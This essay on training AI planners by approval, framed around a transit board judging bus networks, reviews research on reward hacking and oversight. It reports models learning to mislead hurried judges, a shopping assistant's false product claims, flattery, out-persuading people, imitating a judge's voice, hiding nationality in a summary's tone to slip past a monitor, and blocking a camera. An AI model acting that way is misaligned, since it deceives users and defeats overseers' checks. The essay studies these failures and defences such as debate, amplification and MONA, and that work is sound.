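Nobody in either study had tuned the plans to please these particular judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval when answering questions about long stories and writing programs. They rewarded outputs that an automatic stand-in for human judges would pass. Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

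Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. People also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. For the stories, that share rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For the programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

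The story results are weaker than they first looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the part it saw. The reward model never saw the story, so the model being trained could earn a higher reward only by sounding right.

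When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They tried this with only one of the two reward models and didn't repeat the human judging. In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that hurried people can't check long articles either. That is a fair reason to hide the story from the judge, but a poor one for hiding it from the model that has to answer.

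The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

A planner that can't improve its networks, perhaps because it lacks the ridership data, can therefore gain approval only by improving its reports. But giving it the data isn't enough if the board can't tell a good network from a bad one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see every feature of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. They scored each outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on the customer's rating at the end of the conversation steadily raised the ratings, but the score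 fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Language models played the customers in that training, so the result concerns imitations of people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on feedback, over 80 per cent of an assistant's replies got the top rating, but its replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true statements that mislead.

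A milder version of this problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered people so much that it had become unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the episode and cites an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, in which human raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading systems in practice, though they doubt that this carries over directly to feedback from paid raters. GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to reverse it, but people might take much longer to notice a planner flattering a board's assumptions about buses in the middle of a technical appendix.

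### Persuasion in conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI can change people's opinions when it tries to. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

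The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

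The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, and the correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

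This is strong evidence about conversation, but a board reading a written plan can go at its own pace, look things up and put the document down. The planner can't respond to each member's objections as they arise, although with an exact model of the board it could simulate the discussion beforehand and write the answers into the plan. A long plan can also contain far more claims than a 14-minute chat. The experiments didn't test whether these differences help or hurt the board overall.

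The AI in these experiments was also told to persuade. A planner that picks the highest-scoring network is not, but its search may still favour persuasive descriptions. On the other hand, the AI wrote each reply once, rather than choosing the most effective of a million drafts. Still, an average shift of about 13 points is much less than an AI would need to win approval for anything.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted people again five to ten months later. That helps a board only if it can vote again months after the presentation, before it signs the construction contract.

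### Honest plans that people should reject

Many of these failures involve false or slippery statements, but some AI safety researchers argue that a planner that never deceived anyone could also win approval for bad plans, because true statements in a well-chosen order can convince people of more than the statements support. This can happen without anyone intending it if a search or training process favours whatever convinces people.

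Suppose there are 40 relevant facts about a network, 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable, and the board will read a summary containing ten. Of the roughly 848 million possible selections, 184,756 (about one in 4,600) include only favourable facts. A planner that writes 5,000 random summaries has roughly a two-in-three chance of producing at least one that is entirely favourable. If it then submits the summary with the highest modelled approval, the board will read ten true statements and approve a mediocre network. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader would lose little by sticking to the truth, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

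Forbidding this as deception by omission would require the planner to know what the board would consider important, because every summary omits something and only some omissions mislead. Developers used approval because they couldn't write that down. The board could also ask an honest planner which facts the board would most regret not having seen. This would help a great deal with buses, where people know most of what matters, but less with an unfamiliar kind of plan, where neither the board nor the planner may know which question to ask.

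The argument covers two kinds of mistake. People may approve a plan because they want its result, without thinking about what else would happen, as King Midas did when he wished to turn things to gold. They may also approve a procedure whose later decisions they can't foresee. Suppose a plan lets software adjust the routes every month according to what riders seem to want, and also lets it revise its own measure of what they want. Each revision might look reasonable, but after ten years the network might have little to do with what riders wanted at the start, even though the board had honestly approved the process.

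The selection can also happen before anyone writes a plan. If developers question several AI systems and keep the one whose aims sound best, they may choose one that sincerely and openly pursues a bad aim, and deception tests would not detect the problem.

No experiment has yet isolated this effect by searching only among honest descriptions. It would be easy to run one with the bus summaries.

### When people judge better

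The clearest improvement comes from letting people see results before they rate them. In the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning whether the product had what they needed. With these ratings, the true score rose along with satisfaction and ended above zero. In a study with real people, these assistants left customers better off and more satisfied than assistants trained on immediate ratings did.

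The results can be simulated. Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after the purchase, and they argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. A transit board could watch a simulated year of bus service instead of reading a description of one. But the shopping assistants could only recommend existing products. A planner that designs its own bus networks could find ones whose faults the simulator misses, so the search would exploit the simulator's mistakes as well as the board's.

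The time people have to judge also matters. The answer key for the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer the questions given long enough. Wen and colleagues' judges had three minutes, and even before the approval training they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI out-persuaded humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. The research reviewers knew their field well but still overrated the AI's plans until they could see the experiments.

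An opposing argument might help more, since nobody in the persuasion experiments heard the other side during the conversation. Questioning the planner directly is less reliable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" led models to change between 4 and 11 per cent of their answers, although the question contains no information. A planner that responds this way might abandon a sound timetable because a board member questioned it.

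A human model could predict these better-informed verdicts, but it would have to be trained on real ones, which are much harder to collect than quick ratings.

### What makes an approved plan bad

Even when people approve a plan honestly and with time to think, we can often call it bad without claiming to know their interests better than they do, because people approve plans for reasons. A board that approves a network because it expects shorter journeys has made a mistake by its own standard if journeys get longer. Balepur and colleagues could call a plan unhelpful because their participants wanted to answer the questions, and fewer of them did so with that plan.

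This answer depends on knowing why people approved. Residents might vote for a slow tram because they enjoy the view, and a test that measured only journey times would wrongly count their vote as an error. Balepur and colleagues see a similar danger in training AI only on what helps people, which they compare to making people eat their vegetables.

Another standard is what people say afterwards. Liang and colleagues asked the participants in their human study whether they regretted their choices, which lets people apply their own values once they know the facts. This standard fails when the plan has changed the person who answers, as with the board that did not regret the publicity campaign that had won it over.

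The critics of relying on honesty favour a broader standard, which treats approval as one source of evidence about what people value. Other sources include what people do when nobody is asking for their approval, what they enjoy, what they conclude on reflection, what their community thinks, and what they will approve of later. Under this standard, which doesn't require any hidden essence of goodness, a plan is bad if it wins approval today but most of the other evidence counts against it.

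But the kinds of evidence often conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. The standard is easy to apply to the bus network that nobody rides, but harder to apply to whether a city should give up parking spaces for bus lanes, because people's habits, reflections and neighbours may support different answers.

In the studies that measured human error, researchers could check people's judgments against trivia answers, working programs or the known resolution of a television. Hackenburg and colleagues had no such check when their AI persuaded nearly half of a policy's opponents to support it, so they couldn't tell how many of those people had been right to oppose it.

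## Whether the evaluator can be made strong enough for the planner

A board that approved two-minute connections might have rejected them if an assistant had checked the timetable against traffic records. With enough time, tools and AI advisers, an evaluator might detect the flaws in any plan a planner could produce. But in 2022 Alex Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

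These odds are Turner's personal judgement. By his estimate, making the evaluator smarter than the planner raises the chance of success from 5 per cent to only 10 per cent. A planner needs only one plan that fools the evaluator, and Turner doesn't think a modest lead in intelligence makes up for that.

Rohin Shah asked only that the planner be unable to exploit the evaluator's errors. The board could meet that standard even if it wildly overrated one peculiar network, as long as the planner never found that network. Developers can therefore both make the evaluator harder to fool and limit what the planner learns about fooling it.

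### An evaluator that grows with the planner

Christiano's answer is *iterated amplification*, which strengthens the evaluator a little before each new planner arrives. Hubinger (2020) describes several versions in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Each starts with a person answering questions with help from a weak model, usually by splitting a hard question into easier ones and giving those to copies of the model. Developers then train a second model to give, by itself, the answers that the person and the first model gave together. The person uses copies of the second model to answer harder questions, and developers train a third model on those answers.

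In the first round, a board member might have 40 copies of a weak model each check whether one of 40 connections allows enough time in heavy traffic, then combine the answers into a judgment of one timetable. The next model learns to judge a whole timetable at once, so the board member can use 40 copies of it to judge a network. In every round, the evaluator is a person with many copies of the previous model, and the hope is that this combination remains stronger than the single new model it has to check.

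Hubinger gives two reasons why the evaluator might not be strong enough. The new model may find a more efficient way to do what the person and assistants did together, and end up more capable than they were. And even an evaluator stronger than the planner might miss a fault if hiding one is easier than finding one, which is close to Turner's reason for giving 90 per cent. The method also requires people to be able to split up any task that matters. A board that can divide a timetable into connections may have no way to divide the question of whether people will feel safe waiting for a night bus.

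### What the planner knows and the board doesn't

Christiano's standard is that a good evaluator should know everything the planner knows. This is hardest to meet when the planner gains by withholding information. Suppose the planner has learned from council records that a bridge on network A's main route will close next year. The board doesn't know this and rates network A at 0.8 and network B at 0.7. If it knew about the bridge, it would rate A at 0.3. A planner that maximises approval will therefore propose A without mentioning the bridge, because that gets 0.8, while the most it could get after mentioning the bridge is 0.7, by proposing B.

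More time helps the board only if it spends some of it examining the bridge. Its assistants are models from the previous round, and the planner may have learned about the closure since then. The planner may also be relying on a pattern in millions of past journeys that nobody has put into words. If the board approves network A anyway, its approval trains the next model to propose networks like A, and that model then becomes the board's assistant. A blind spot in one round can therefore persist in every later one, and the evaluator appears to keep up with the planner while falling further behind.

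The danger is greater in *approval-based amplification*, where developers train each new model to produce whatever the assisted person rates most highly, instead of what that person would have produced. Hubinger acknowledges that if people recognise good ideas more easily than they think of them, this version can find plans that no person would have written. But it also rewards each model for fooling the person. With unlimited training, the version trained by imitation would behave like a huge tree of people consulting one another. In the approval version, people would alternate with models, and each model would produce whatever a person advised by an earlier model rates most highly. Hubinger thinks it would be quite hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe. He also warns that convincing but bad ideas could make the method look better than it is until they fail.

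In one variant, the person first works out what they would have done, then scores the model's answer by how closely it matches. This removes the planner's reward for fooling people, but also any reward for finding a better network than the assisted board would have drawn.

### A second system that argues against the plan

Somebody with a reason to mention the bridge would solve the board's problem. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. A critic that is rewarded when the board lowers its rating of network A will mention the bridge if it knows about it. The critic is more likely to know about the bridge if it is as capable as the planner.

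Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for one statement, which might be the false one. They also tested weaker AI models as judges.

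| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but more than 40 per cent of them were still wrong afterwards. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, too few to be sure that people who read a debate ended up more accurate than those who heard one adviser. Chance could also explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4, but not the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model.

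Pooling people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Taken literally, these results suggest that members of a transit board should read the arguments and vote separately, without meeting to discuss them.

A critic also needs to be competent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports debate experiments on code, including a pair in which the debater could solve 65 per cent of problems alone and the judge 52 per cent. Debate helped in those experiments only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). So a board gains little from a critic that knows no more about buses than the board does.

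### Training against a judge with a critic

Unlike Carro's team, Kenton and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah, trained their models to win over the judge. Their planner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the planner's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution and received the remaining share as its reward.

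Without a critic, the planner learned to fool the judge. Its solutions began to include comments that imitated the judge's voice, first in about 90 per cent of cases and eventually in nearly all. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the planner's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the planner's accuracy held up. At its best, the planner trained with a critic solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when rewards were based on the correct answers.

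The gain in peak accuracy is small. It is more useful that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. This is some evidence for Shah's standard, since the judge had many faults and the planner mostly failed to exploit them.

But the critic exploited the judge when it could. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The team had to limit objections to 150 words, and it regards fooling the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. A rebuttal from the planner improved that judge's decisions, but both the planner and the critic also started using bold type and capital letters.

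The gap in ability was also small, since the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the new problems on its own, not far below the planner's best. The problems also had definite answers, which the planner and critic could both work out. A board that has to weigh shorter journeys against quieter streets would find it harder to tell a sound objection from a trivial one.

### How success changes with the ability gap

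Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the overseer is much weaker. They used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If an overseer's rating is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

so an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. From the results, they fitted lines that relate skill at each game to general ability, and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable overall.

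The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding sabotage hidden in code, and 9.4 per cent for a war game in which an AI tries to escape from its company. The debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

These estimates allow for several rounds of checking. In each round, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every round has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each round. Engels and colleagues worked out when extra rounds improve that chance, and their formula can be used to test Christiano's plan. Suppose the planner is 1,200 points more capable than the first evaluator, and general ability improves judging and deceiving at the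 same rate. If judging is easier, so that an evaluator would be rated 800 points above an equally capable planner, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of seven succeeds 83 per cent. If equally capable evaluators and planners are evenly matched, a single check succeeds about once in 1,000 and a longer chain does worse.

Amplification in rounds can only increase an advantage that evaluators already have over planners. Turner's 95 per cent is a claim about evaluators and planners of equal ability, so if he is right, more rounds won't help.

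The games don't settle whether the evaluator is strong enough for the planner. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In the code game, extra ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models wrote more sabotage that worked, not because it was harder to spot. The models also acted deceptively only because they were instructed to, and none had trained for long against a particular overseer, which is how Kenton's planner learned to imitate its judge.

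### MONA and approval of single steps

MONA, the training method that David Lindner described on AXRP, removes the reward for tricks that take several steps to pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper that Shah also worked on, changed what each step earns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose step i to increase

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the last. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), it learns to increase only

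rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the evaluator's forecast, made before seeing any results, of how useful the step will be later on. The system can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the evaluator as they come up. It gains nothing from a step that secretly prepares a later trick.

The team tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned rewards when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

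In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The team arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while a simple rule about income and spending was right 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary system learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA system was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

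The third was a simple game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary system blocked the camera and scored twice, but the MONA system did not. In each comparison, both systems had the same evaluations available, so the improvement didn't depend on anybody noticing the trick.

But a system trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the evaluator can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn it. The researchers developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people will no longer understand, and they don't recommend it for present systems, which people can still mostly monitor and correct.

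MONA also does not prevent a trick that fits in a single step, such as submitting a finished network with a persuasive report. As in Christiano's design, the board has to judge pieces small enough to assess accurately.

### Which prediction the evaluator should make

The tricks returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the team scored each summary by how well a fixed decision-making model did with it. The summariser soon learned to signal nationality through its tone again, because that improved the model's decisions.

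Farquhar and colleagues warn that a very good forecaster can cause the same problem. If the evaluator used a prediction market to forecast how useful a summary would be, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid the price up. The evaluator would then reward a trick it had not detected. A human model used for this purpose should therefore predict what the person would expect from a step, not what will follow from it. The evaluator could become less safe here if the model gets better at predicting the world, but not if it gets better at predicting the person.

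Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval in the camera game with two learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. In the best run the system never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for exact approval in the original experiment. Heath attributes this to too little training. He used 1,536 training steps, while the original used about a million. His predictor also learned from examples of the camera trick, so somebody had to know about the trick beforehand. The result shows only that a learned evaluator can be harmless when the planner has barely begun to optimise.

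### A simulated board with more time and more help

An exact model of the board would benefit from advisers and critics just as the board does, and it could use far more of them. Developers could run the model as if the board had a month, a staff of engineers and a critic for every route, and do this for each of a million networks. Hubinger notes that amplification doesn't need a real person every time, since a model can replace the person in some cases, particularly where it is confident. A good human model could therefore make the evaluator much stronger than any board the city could afford to convene. This, rather than saving the board's time, is the best argument for using one.

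Existing models may not respond to help as people do. Carro and colleagues tested some AI judges with their own opinions and instructed others to hold the false beliefs that half of their human participants held. Of the Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs, 13 per cent gave the right answer before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 17 to 6 per cent, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Developers had not trained these models on records of real people changing their minds, and such training might help a lot. Still, a model that matches the board's first impressions could be quite wrong about what the board would conclude after hearing a critic.

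Longer simulations also give errors more time to build up. If a simulated board member has a 1 per cent chance each day of reasoning in a way the real one wouldn't, the chance of at least one departure within a year is about 97 per cent. Many would be harmless, but a planner that searches for high scores will favour plans that exploit the rest.

Real people also learn from being fooled, so even an exact model of them can fall short if it stays fixed. Suppose developers copy the board perfectly on Monday morning and use the copy to score a million networks. The copy scores every network as the board would have that morning, so a trick that works once will work each time. This happened with Kenton's unchanging judge, which kept accepting solutions that imitated its own voice. The real board would probably become suspicious after the tenth report with the same reassuring phrase on page one.

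Developers could let the simulated board remember the plans it has already seen, but it would also remember whatever had persuaded it. No simulation can supply a record of how the buses ran, because nobody has run them yet. A real board that approves two-minute connections hears from stranded passengers within a week and asks about connections the next time. To teach the model the same lesson, developers have to collect the complaints and retrain it before it judges another network. MONA's results suggest using those complaints to judge later plans, but not to set the planner's reward for the network that caused them.
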